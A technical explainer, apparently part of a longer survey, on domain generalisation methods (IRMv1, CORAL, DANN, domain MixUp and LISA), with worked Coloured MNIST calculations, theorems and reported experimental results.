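In classification, the output is usually the log-odds of a class, so multiplying it by w makes the model more or less confident. For example, a model trained on Coloured MNIST might use only colour and assign 85% probability to the label that the colour suggests. This model is overconfident in the first training domain, where colour is right 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second, where it is right 90% of the time. The derivative is 0.087 in the first domain and −0.087 in the second. No single level of confidence is best in both, so the penalty is positive for any colour rule that does better than chance. A model that uses only the digit can assign 75% probability, which is correct in both domains, so its penalty is zero.

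One multiplier is a weak test of invariance. A model's confidence can be right on average but wrong for particular values of its output, and IRMv1 checks only the average. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a non-invariant model could have both a low loss and a low penalty, and other researchers later constructed such models.

### The role of λ

As λ tends to infinity, the solution of IRMv1 approaches a model that satisfies the penalty's condition exactly. For the regression example, we can calculate how quickly this happens.

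| λ | Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficient of X₂ | Mean squared error, averaged over training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 11.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 13.4 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The coefficient of X₂ falls slowly because the penalty is very flat near the right answer. If a is adjusted to suit b, the penalty is proportional to b⁴, so a small reliance on X₂ adds almost nothing to the penalty but noticeably reduces the loss. Even this small reliance matters in a domain where X₂ takes extreme values.

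Coloured MNIST also needs a large λ. The classifier that combines digit and colour optimally for the training data has a penalty of only 0.007, summed over the two domains, and its log loss is 0.42 lower than the digit rule's. The digit rule therefore scores better on IRMv1 only if λ is above about 62.

Accuracy on the training domains is usually highest when λ is zero, so a developer can't use it to choose λ and needs other evidence of how the model will do in a new domain.

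### One training step

In practice, the risks and derivatives are estimates from small batches of data. The short program that Arjovsky and colleagues include in their paper works as follows:

1. Shuffle the examples from each domain and divide them into two halves.
2. Compute the model's outputs and multiply them by a number w, which equals 1.
3. Average the loss over each half, and differentiate each average with respect to w. Call the results g₁ and g₂.
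4. Use the product g₁g₂ as the estimate of the domain's penalty.
5. Add the losses from all domains to λ times the penalties, and take a gradient step on the parameters of Φ. Leave w at 1.

The program uses two halves because squaring the derivative from a single batch g would give an estimate that is too high on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g), \qquad \mathbb{E}[g_1 g_2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2$$

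The second equation holds because the halves are independent samples from the same domain. The squared version would penalize even a perfectly invariant model because of sampling noise, and the penalty would be larger for smaller batches. The product avoids this bias, though it can be negative on any given step.

The program, which solves a small regression problem, multiplies the loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000. For neural networks, the timing of the penalty seems to matter as well as its size. According to the notes to *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an unofficial reimplementation whose author had trouble finding stable settings, the original code keeps the penalty at zero for the first iterations and then abruptly raises it to a high value. The network therefore starts with ordinary ERM and learns some useful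 features before the penalty takes effect.

### The guarantee for linear models

Finding a model that is invariant across the training domains is useful only if it is also invariant across new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a result of this kind, their Theorem 9, for linear models. They assume that the data in every domain have the form

$$Y = Z_1 \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon, \qquad X = S(Z_1, Z_2)$$

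Z₁ holds the variables the model should use, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ holds everything else and may be correlated with both Z₁ and ε in a way that changes between domains. The developer sees Z₁ and Z₂ only through X, a d-dimensional linear mixture of the two. The mixing matrix S is the same in every domain, and some linear map must recover Z₁ from X.

Let Φ be a d × d matrix of rank r, so it retains r independent combinations of the inputs. According to the theorem, if the training domains are diverse enough, a head on top of Φ satisfies the normal equations in all of them if and only if the resulting predictor is the invariant one in every possible domain.

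"Diverse enough" has two parts. The number of training domains must be greater than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

The domains must also differ in enough directions. For a vector x, let

$$q_d(x) = \mathbb{E}_d\left[X X^\top\right] x - \mathbb{E}_d\left[X \varepsilon\right]$$

For every x other than zero, the vectors that the training domains produce must span a space of more than d − r dimensions.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a predictor other than the invariant one satisfies the normal equations in all training domains, and let x be the difference between its coefficients and the invariant predictor's. Rewriting the normal equations gives Φq_d(x) = 0 for every training domain, so the vectors q_d(x) all lie in the set that Φ maps to zero. That set has d − r dimensions, but by the diversity assumption the vectors span more than d − r dimensions, so no such predictor exists.

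The result needs weaker assumptions than the corresponding theorem for invariant causal prediction. It doesn't require Gaussian data, particular kinds of experiment or a causal graph, and it holds even when the useful variables are mixed with the others. Its main weakness is the number of training domains it requires. A linear model of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, with a representation of rank 10, would need at least 853. A representation of higher rank needs fewer but has less room to discard Z₂.

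Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two domains are often enough in practice. The regression example above supports this claim. With d = 2 and r = 1, the theorem requires at least four domains, but two were enough to exclude every predictor except the X₁ rule and zero.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* also proves that the second part of the diversity assumption fails only for a set of covariance matrices of measure zero, so domains with randomly chosen covariances would almost certainly satisfy it. But real domains do not differ at random. The assumption fails in the regression example, no matter how many values of σ² the developer collects. The combination 2X₁ − X₂ is uncorrelated with Y in every domain, so a representation consisting only of that combination, with a head of zero, satisfies all the normal equations. The failure is harmless here because the predictor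 is useless and has a high loss, but it shows that domains that vary in only one respect can be less informative than their number suggests.

The theorem also assumes that the expectations are known and the constraints are satisfied exactly, so it does not cover small samples or finite values of λ.

Most importantly, the result has no version for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each additional domain also removes one degree of freedom from the possible representations in the nonlinear case. They report that they could neither formulate a suitable diversity assumption nor prove that it usually holds, and left the problem for future work. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), a later attempt to fill the gap, starts from the original result's restriction to linear representations and heads. For image classifiers, the original case for IRM therefore rests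 on an analogy with linear models and on experiments.

### The original experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of the regression example. The cause and the effect each had ten dimensions, and the three training domains had noise levels of 0.2, 2 and 5. The experiments varied in three respects, which gave eight set-ups:

- The model saw either the variables themselves or a scrambled mixture of them.
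- A hidden ten-dimensional variable either influenced the cause, the effect and Y together, or was absent.
- The noise that changed between domains was either the noise in Y or the noise in the effect.

For each method, *Invariant Risk Minimization* measured the error in the coefficients on the causes and the size of the coefficients on the effects, which should be zero. IRM had the most accurate coefficients of both kinds in every set-up, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most variables, so it gave little weight to the effects but made large errors on the causes.

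These results go beyond the theorem because the experiments used only three domains, whereas the theorem would require 13 for 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, and because half the set-ups contained a hidden variable that violates the theorem's assumptions. But the data came from linear equations with a stable relationship between cause and label, which is the situation IRM was designed for. The developer of a real system would not know whether such a relationship exists.

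For the second experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on Coloured MNIST, ten times with each method. They also trained a network with ERM on greyscale versions of the images, which shows what a network can achieve without colour. The table gives mean accuracies and standard deviations over the ten runs. The last two rows are theoretical values.

| Method | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, test domain |
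|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Ideal invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM's training accuracy was higher than 85%, the most any rule could achieve on new images from the same two domains, so the network had probably memorized some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher.

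IRM was still 6 points less accurate at test than the greyscale network, and its results varied more from run to run. Its accuracy also fell 4 points from training to test, compared with half a point for the greyscale network, which suggests that it still used colour to some extent. To check this, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. If the model were invariant, the curves for the three domains would coincide. IRM's curves were much closer together than ERM's, but they separated at extreme outputs, where the network was most confident. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few examples at those extremes for the penalty to detect small differences between the training domains.

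The results show that a nonlinear network trained with IRMv1 can learn to mostly stop relying on a nuisance attribute without any labels for it, but not that the method works on photographs, where the developer has to find domains in which the unwanted correlation varies and the useful one does not. On the paper's web page, last modified in April 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", but they think it is too early to give up.

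## How do CORAL, DANN and domain MixUp work?

CORAL and DANN add a term to the training loss that penalizes differences in features across domains. Domain MixUp instead blends training examples from different domains, without adding a penalty.

### CORAL

CORAL is short for "correlation alignment". Sun and Saenko (2016) developed the version for neural networks, *Deep CORAL*, for unsupervised domain adaptation with a single labelled domain. An earlier version applied a linear transformation to the features of a trained network, then trained a separate classifier on the transformed features. Deep CORAL compares the domains in the training loss, so the network itself learns features that are similar in both.

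Suppose that Φ produces k features, with covariance matrix C₁ in one domain and C₂ in the other. The CORAL loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4k^2} \left\| C_1 - C_2 \right\|_F^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The diagonal entries of a covariance matrix are the variances of the features, and the others describe how pairs of features vary together.

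The full training loss is the classification loss plus λ times the CORAL loss. The CORAL loss would be useless alone, because a network could reduce it to zero by mapping every image to the same point. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. In one experiment with photographs of office objects, the CORAL distance between the domains grew to at least 100 times as large without the CORAL loss (λ = 0) as with it.

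Here is a small example with two features and three images per domain:

| | Features of the three images | Variances | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Domain 2 | (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) | 1 and 1 | −1 |

Each feature takes the same values in both domains, but the two features rise together in domain 1 and move in opposite directions in domain 2. The difference between the covariance matrices is

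$$C_1 - C_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squares add up to 8, and 4k² is 16, so the CORAL loss is 0.5.

Now add 10 to every feature value in domain 2. The two sets of images are far apart, but the covariances have not changed, so the loss is still 0.5. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use for domain generalisation therefore matches the means μ as well. With several training domains, one can average the penalty over all pairs of domains, where each pair d and d′ contributes

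$$\frac{1}{k}\left\| \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \right\|^2 + \frac{1}{k^2}\left\| C_d - C_{d'} \right\|_F^2$$

For the original example this is 0 + 2 = 2, and after the shift it is 100 + 2 = 102.

Distributions can still differ when their means and covariances agree. Suppose a single feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in one domain. In another domain it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both, so the penalty is zero. But the feature's absolute value is always 1 in the first domain and never 1 in the second, so a head could identify the domain of every image. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), a later chapter on the method, acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics but reports that it works fairly well in practice.

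Coloured MNIST shows how weak the CORAL penalty can be even when it is not zero. A representation might consist of two features, one equal to 1 for high digits and 0 for low ones, and the other equal to 1 for red and 0 for green. Their means and variances are the same in both training domains, but their covariance is 0.075 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so the CORAL loss is only 0.00008. A representation of colour alone has a CORAL loss of zero, but its log loss is 0.07 higher. Training with CORAL would therefore keep both features unless λ were above about 870, and with a larger λ it would keep only colour, which does no better at test.

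The CORAL loss has the same loophole that IRM's penalty had before Arjovsky and colleagues held the head fixed. Halving the features and doubling the head's weights cuts the loss to a sixteenth without changing the predictions. Sun and Saenko applied the loss to the outputs of the last layer, where shrinking the values does change the predictions. Applying it to an earlier layer requires some other constraint on the weights.

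The estimates are also noisy, because each training step computes covariances from a small batch. Sun and Saenko used batches of 128 to compare the covariances of 31 outputs. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features before its last layer, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Batches of 32 images per domain are too small to determine that many numbers. Two batches from the same domain will have different covariances, so the loss stays above zero even when there is nothing left to align.

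### DANN

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) replaces fixed statistics with a domain classifier, a second network that predicts the domain from the features. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) bases the method on the error bound from domain adaptation theory. The bound's distance term is small if no classifier can tell the domains apart.

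Let c be the domain classifier and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. DANN solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \max_{c}\ \Big( \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(w(\Phi(X)), Y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(c(\Phi(X)), D)\right] \Big)$$

The domain classifier c appears only in the second term, which has a minus sign, so maximizing over c means predicting the domain as accurately as possible. The representation has to keep the label loss low while making the domain loss high. In domain adaptation, the second term includes unlabelled images from the new domain. In domain generalisation, both terms use only the training domains. With N training domains, the domain classifier chooses among N classes, as in *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019), which attaches a separate domain classifier to each of several layers.

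Ordinary training software lowers a loss and has no setting for raising one in part of the network. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the first paper on the method, solved this with a gradient reversal layer between Φ and the domain classifier. When the network computes its predictions, the layer passes the features on unchanged. When the gradients flow back, the layer multiplies them by −λ. One training step then goes as follows:

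1. Draw a batch of examples from each domain and compute their features.
2. Compute the label loss from the head and the domain loss from the domain classifier.
3. Adjust the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
4. Adjust the head to lower the label loss.
5. Adjust the parameters θ of the representation to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{label}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{domain}}}{\partial \theta} \right)$$

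Here η is the learning rate. Suppose that λ is 1 and that, for one parameter, the derivative of the label loss is 0.2 and the derivative of the domain loss is 0.5. Training on the label loss alone would lower this parameter, but DANN raises it because the difference, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, is negative.

Ganin and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with points in two interlocking crescents, one for each label. The new domain contained similar but unlabeled crescents, rotated by 35 degrees. A small ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, whereas DANN with the same architecture classified them all correctly. The example suits DANN because both domains have the same proportion of each label and the rotation is too small to move one crescent into the other's place.

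### What the domain classifier measures

If ε is the domain classifier's error rate on two equally large domains, Ganin and colleagues estimate the distance between the feature distributions as

$$2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

This is 0 when the classifier is at chance and 2 when it is always right. A weak classifier can make the estimate too low. In the example that CORAL could not detect, a domain classifier with a single threshold on the feature would be right 69% of the time, while one that could use the feature's absolute value would always be right. Ganin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires the domain classifier to be able to represent every rule that the head can.

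DANN trains on the cross-entropy loss rather than the error rate. For two equally large domains, the lowest possible cross-entropy is

$$\ln 2 - \mathrm{JS}\big(p_1(\Phi), p_2(\Phi)\big)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical and ln 2 when they don't overlap. With a perfect domain classifier, DANN therefore minimizes the label loss plus λ times this divergence, apart from a constant. The divergence is zero only if the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, so a perfect domain classifier enforces marginal independence in full, including the differences that CORAL overlooks.

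### Class-conditional DANN

Class-conditional DANN compares the domains' features separately for each label, for example by giving the domain classifier the label as an extra input. If cows are more common in one country, the domain classifier can use that fact, but changing Φ can't remove it, so it doesn't affect how the features are learned. Only differences between countries within the same class, such as between one country's cows and another's, affect the representation. The method needs labels in every domain it compares. These are available in domain generalisation, but in unsupervised adaptation the developer would have to guess the labels in the new domain.

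For the two training domains of Coloured MNIST, we can calculate how a perfect domain classifier would do with each version of the method.

| Representation | Log loss on the label | DANN: best domain accuracy | DANN: divergence | Class-conditional: best domain accuracy | Class-conditional: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit alone | 0.56 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Colour alone | 0.42 | 50% | 0 | 55% | 0.010 |
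| Digit and colour | 0.35 | 52.5% | 0.0014 | 55% | 0.010 |

Under DANN's objective, colour alone scores better than the digit alone at every value of λ, because both have zero divergence and colour has the lower label loss. The combination of digit and colour scores best when λ is below about 48, and colour alone scores best above that. Putting more weight on marginal independence can therefore make DANN discard the digit.

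Class-conditional DANN favors the digit once λ is above about 21. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use a default of 1 for both versions and search from 0.01 to 100, so most of their range would be too low for this problem even with a perfect domain classifier. The small divergences also give the domain classifier little to learn from. It has to detect that 80% of label-1 images are red in one domain and 90% in the other, and an imperfect classifier might miss this difference.

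### Attributes that leak past the adversary

Real domain classifiers are never perfect, so a classifier's failure during training is weak evidence that the features contain no information about the domain. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary with a gradient reversal layer discouraged the features from encoding the writer's race, gender or age. They inferred race from dialect and location. Each combination of label and attribute was equally common in the data, so the attribute did not help with the task and random guessing would identify it 50% of the time.

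After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the features and trained a new classifier, which they call an attacker, to predict the attribute. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
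| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was about 50% in all four cases. On the sentiment task, it was 49.0%, while the attacker's was 56.0%. Adversarial training removed some information, but for gender and age it reduced the attacker's above-chance accuracy by only about a fifth. On sentences that neither network had seen in training, the attacker recovered race from the sentiment features more often, 59.7% of the time.

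A plausible explanation is that the adversary has to learn from features that keep changing. Each training step changes the representation to defeat the current adversary, which can reduce the adversary's accuracy to chance without removing the information. The attacker learns from fixed features, so it has time to find what remains. Elazar and Goldberg rule out a different explanation, that the network removed the attributes only from its training examples. An attacker could recover the attributes from those examples too, with 58% to 64% accuracy on a part held out from the attacker's training.

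Making the adversary stronger helped only partly. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced recovery of race on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn the main task. A λ of 5 also left sentiment accuracy at chance. No single setting worked best on every task, and none removed the attribute completely.

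The leak matters to a developer who needs marginal independence, for example because other people will build new classifiers on the same features. The leak does not prove that the head uses the attribute, since the head may give no weight to the part of the features that encodes it. A developer can check for leaks by training a new classifier to predict the attribute from the frozen features and testing it on new examples. The attribute has leaked if that classifier does better than chance, but a failure to beat chance does not rule out a leak, because a more powerful classifier might still succeed.

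### Matching features when label rates differ

Perfect matching can be worse than imperfect matching. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with a lower bound on the errors in two domains s and t. Let d_JS be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this time with logarithms to base 2, so that the distance runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label that the input determines, any head on top of Φ satisfies

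$$\mathrm{Error}_s + \mathrm{Error}_t \ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\Big( d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_s, Y_t) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\Phi_s, \Phi_t) \Big)^2$$

provided that the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions.

The proof compares four distributions in order: the true labels in s, the predictions in s, the predictions in t, and the true labels in t. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the first and last is at most the sum of the three distances between neighbors. In each domain, the distance between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error rate. The distance between the two sets of predictions is at most the distance between the features, because applying the same head to two distributions can't move them further apart. If the features are close together, the error in one or both domains must be large enough to cover the remaining difference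 in labels.

In the earlier example, 50% of the animals are cows in one country and 90% in the other, so the distance between the label distributions is 0.383. If the feature distributions match perfectly, the two countries' error rates add up to at least ½ × 0.383², or 7.3%. If the distance between the feature distributions is 0.2, the minimum is 1.7%, and at 0.383 or more the bound no longer applies.

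The true minimum for perfectly matched features is much higher. A model using such features must predict "cow" equally often in both countries, so its two error rates add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest, but it has the advantage of also covering features that match only approximately.

CORAL has a similar problem even though it doesn't match whole distributions. If every feature has the same mean in both countries, a linear head has the same average output in both, but the correct averages differ by 40 percentage points.

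*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the bound that better feature alignment leads to higher joint error. Strictly, alignment raises the minimum possible error. A poor model can improve in other ways at the same time, so its actual error need not rise until it nears that minimum.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect by training DANN to transfer between three digit datasets with different label rates. In all four transfers they plot, accuracy in the new domain rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but ordinary overfitting to the training domain could produce a similar curve.

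As Coloured MNIST showed, equal label rates do not make marginal matching safe. Zhao and colleagues construct a starker example with a single input x:

- In domain s, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½.
- In domain t, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½.

The rule "label 1 if x is between −½ and 1½" is right on every example in both domains. If Φ adds 1 to x in domain s and subtracts 1 in domain t, the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so they match perfectly. But matching them creates a label conflict, because a feature above ½ now means label 1 in domain s and label 0 in domain t. Every classifier on these features is wrong in exactly one domain at each point, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The lower bound is zero here because the label rates are equal.

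Class-conditional matching would rule out this Φ, because the label-1 examples fall in the upper half of the interval in one domain and the lower half in the other. It also avoids the problem of differing label rates, because it allows "cow" features to be more common in domains with more cows.

### Domain MixUp

MixUp is a form of data augmentation that trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. In domain MixUp, the two examples come from different domains. If (xᵢ, yᵢ) comes from one domain and (xⱼ, yⱼ) from another, the new example is

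$$\tilde{x} = m x_i + (1 - m) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = m y_i + (1 - m) y_j, \qquad m \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$$

The labels are vectors with one entry per class, so blending a cow and a camel with m = 0.7 gives the label "70% cow, 30% camel". The blended image looks like a double exposure of the two photographs. *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup* (2020) also describes a version that blends examples from all the training domains at once.

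The Beta distribution has a density proportional to

$$m^{\alpha - 1} (1 - m)^{\alpha - 1}$$

for m between 0 and 1. It is symmetric around ½. When α is 1, every value of m is equally likely. When α is large, most blends are close to half and half. When α is small, most of them are close to one of the two originals. With α = 0.2, the default that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use, about two thirds of the mixing weights are below 0.1 or above 0.9.

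Domain MixUp assumes, as *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization* (2022) spells out, that a linear blend of inputs should have the same linear blend of labels. A model whose prediction jumps from "certainly a cow" to "certainly a camel" between two photographs has a high loss on the blends, so training favours predictions that change gradually from one example to another. Because each pair comes from different domains, the blends also fill some of the space between the domains, which may help if a new hospital's scans look like a mixture of those from the old ones.

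The MixUp loss does not require the features to be independent of the attribute, although Wiles and colleagues describe it that way. The loss depends only on the final predictions for blended images and does not compare domains, so Φ can encode the domain of every image without increasing the loss. A rule whose predictions change gradually can also still depend on the wrong feature, such as colour in Coloured MNIST.

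Let the colour feature be 1 for red, 0 for green and something in between for a blend. In the pooled training data, 85% of red images and 15% of green images have label 1, so the best prediction from colour is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{colour}) = 0.15 + 0.7 \times \text{colour}$$

Suppose we now blend random pairs from the pooled data. The expected label of a blend is the weighted average of the expected labels of its parts, and its colour is the weighted average of their colours, so the same formula gives the expected label for every blend. Colour remains as useful to the model as before, and the colour rule's predictions already change gradually with colour, so MixUp does not push the model away from that rule.

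The same is true if every pair consists of one image from each training domain. Before blending, the correlation between colour and label is 0.6 in the first domain, 0.8 in the second and 0.7 overall. Blending reduces the covariance of colour and label, and it reduces both of their variances by the same factor:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{c}, \tilde{y})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{c})\, \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y})}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2] \times (0.15 + 0.20)}{\mathbb{E}[m^2] \times (0.25 + 0.25)} = 0.7$$

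The factor cancels, so the correlation stays at 0.7 for every value of α.

*FIXED* (2022) makes a related criticism, arguing that plain MixUp can't separate domain information from class information, and that random blending can create noisy examples that make the classes harder to distinguish. It proposes blending domain-invariant features instead of raw inputs and enlarging the margins between classes. This approach still needs a method for making the features invariant.

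### LISA: choosing which pairs to mix

Blending can break a spurious correlation if the method chooses the pairs carefully. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, call their version LISA. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and a mixing weight m.
2. With probability p, choose intra-label mixing. Otherwise, choose intra-domain mixing.
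3. For intra-label mixing, pair each example with a random one that has the same label but comes from a different domain. For intra-domain mixing, pair it with one from the same domain that has a different label.
4. Blend each pair and train on the results.

Yao and colleagues use a version of Coloured MNIST in which the colour is the domain and 80% of the images of each class have the same colour. Of 100 images with label 1, for example, 80 are red and 20 are green. Intra-label mixing pairs each red image with a green one and each green image with a red one. A blend that starts from a red image has a share m of red, and one that starts from a green image has a share 1 − m. Because the Beta distribution is symmetric, the share of red has the same distribution in both cases. Blends with label 0 also have this distribution, so the correlation between colour and label falls from 0.6 to zero.

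Intra-domain mixing also removes the correlation between color and label. A blend of two red images with different labels is still fully red, but its label is m or 1 − m, where m is the mixing weight, and these average ½. The same is true of green blends, so the model has to look at the digits to predict the label.

The effect of intra-label mixing depends on how the developer defines the domains. In the original Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, so a same-label pair from these two domains usually has the same colour. If m is uniform, intra-label mixing raises the correlation between colour and label from 0.70 to 0.77, because blending removes some of the random variation in colour but keeps the average difference in colour between the labels. Yao and colleagues make the general point that intra-label mixing cancels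 a spurious correlation when the two domains correlate differently with the label.

Their experiment on Coloured MNIST supports the calculation. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with ERM, 3.1% with random pairs and 73.3% with LISA. Blending only images that shared both label and colour gave 24.0%. Giving more weight to the small groups, without any blending, gave 66.0%, and combining that with random pairs gave 71.8%. Most of LISA's advantage on this problem may therefore come from balancing the groups. Pairing each red image with label 1 with a green image with label 1 makes the rare green images appear far more often.

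Yao and colleagues also tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify the domain from the model's outputs. On Coloured MNIST, its accuracy was 83% after ERM, 92% after mixing random pairs and 58% after LISA, so random mixing made the domain easier to identify. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is the domain, the accuracy was 95% after ERM and still 90% after LISA. Some of this is unavoidable, because if most waterbirds appear in front of water, even a model that uses only the bird will have outputs that help to predict the background.

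Yao and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simple case with two labels and two domains. They assume that the features in each of the four groups follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and that changing the label shifts the average features by the same amount in both domains. If the spurious correlation is strong enough, and the group sizes and mixing weights meet some further conditions, LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or random mixing once there is enough data. Assuming an equal shift guarantees that one linear rule suits both domains, so the theorem does not cover problems in which no such rule exists.

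LISA is less useful when there is little spurious correlation to remove. Yao and colleagues found that mixing random pairs worked better than LISA on datasets without spurious correlation. On three datasets of medical, satellite and cell images, where domain and label were only weakly related, they got the best results by mixing images with the same label regardless of domain. Intra-label mixing is also hard to apply to tasks such as object detection, where few examples share exactly the same label.

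### The methods compared

The methods need different amounts of tuning. In the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, each version of DANN has five settings of its own, plus separate learning rates for the domain classifier and the rest of the network. IRM has two such settings and domain MixUp has one. The table includes IRMv1 for comparison.

| Method | Needs | Penalizes | Cost | Typical failure |
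|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Domain labels; class labels in at least one domain | Differences between domains in feature means and covariances | Covariance matrices for each batch; one penalty weight | Misses other differences; accepts a spurious feature that is equally common in every domain |
| DANN | Domain labels; class labels in at least one domain | Features from which the domain classifier can predict the domain | A second network; unstable training; many settings | Information leaks past the domain classifier; errors rise when label rates differ |
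| Class-conditional DANN | Domain and class labels in every domain it compares | Features that reveal the domain among examples with the same label | As for DANN, with fewer examples per comparison | Leaks as in DANN; rejects useful features if the mix of examples within a class differs between domains |
| Domain MixUp | Domain and class labels | Nothing directly; its loss is high for abrupt changes between examples | Very little; one setting for the Beta distribution | Preserves the spurious correlation |
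| LISA | Domain and class labels, with examples of the same label in several domains | Nothing directly; its blends make the attribute less useful | Very little computation; the developer must choose how to form pairs | Fails to break the correlation if it has the same direction in every domain |
| IRMv1 | Domain and class labels, with a spurious correlation that varies between domains | A head that could improve in some domain by rescaling its output | An extra derivative for each domain; a large penalty weight and careful timing | Gives a small penalty to some models that still use the attribute |

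## What happens when each value of the attribute is treated as a domain?

CORAL, DANN, domain MixUp and IRM all need domain labels, but many datasets are a single pool of examples that records the nuisance attribute and has no obvious division into domains. A common approach is to divide the pool by the attribute itself, so that all red images form one domain and all green images another. On Coloured MNIST, this division leads IRM to accept the predictor it was designed to reject, but makes class-conditional DANN more effective.

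### The recipe

Wiles and colleagues apply the recipe to six image datasets. For each dataset, they choose one property as the label and another as the nuisance attribute, and they treat each value of that attribute as a domain. The numbers in brackets are counts of possible values.

| Dataset | Images | Label | Nuisance attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Drawings of simple shapes | Shape (3) | Colour (3) |
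| MPI3D | Photographs of objects on a robotic arm | Shape (6) | Object colour (6) |
| Shapes3D | Shapes in a synthetic room | Shape (4) | Object colour (10) |
| SmallNORB | Toys | Category (5) | Lighting (6) for spurious correlation, viewing angle (18) for the other shifts |
| Camelyon17 | Cells | Tumour or no tumour (2) | Hospital (5) |
| iWildCam | Camera-trap pictures | Animal (186) | Location (324) |

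Performance depends on which attribute is the label. When Wiles and colleagues swapped the roles of shape and colour on dSprites, so that the models had to predict the colour of shapes absent from the training data, every method was almost perfect.

In the spurious-correlation version of these datasets, the attribute almost determines the label. In Camelyon17, the hospital determines the label for all but the N exceptions. If the features had the same distribution in all five hospitals, the model's answers would be independent of the hospital and therefore almost independent of the label, so the model could do little better than guess. Requiring marginal independence makes sense here only if the developer first resamples the data to break the correlation.

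Wiles and colleagues say that they oversampled the rare combinations of label and attribute in their "standard" set-up, which is ordinary training with various network architectures, but it is unclear whether they did so for every method. Their descriptions of IRM, CORAL, DANN and MixUp do not mention resampling. According to the documentation of *Distribution Shift Framework* (2022), the code they released, the training algorithm and the type of shift are separate settings, and the user assigns a sampling probability to each part of the data. This suggests, but does not prove, that they used the same sampling for every algorithm.

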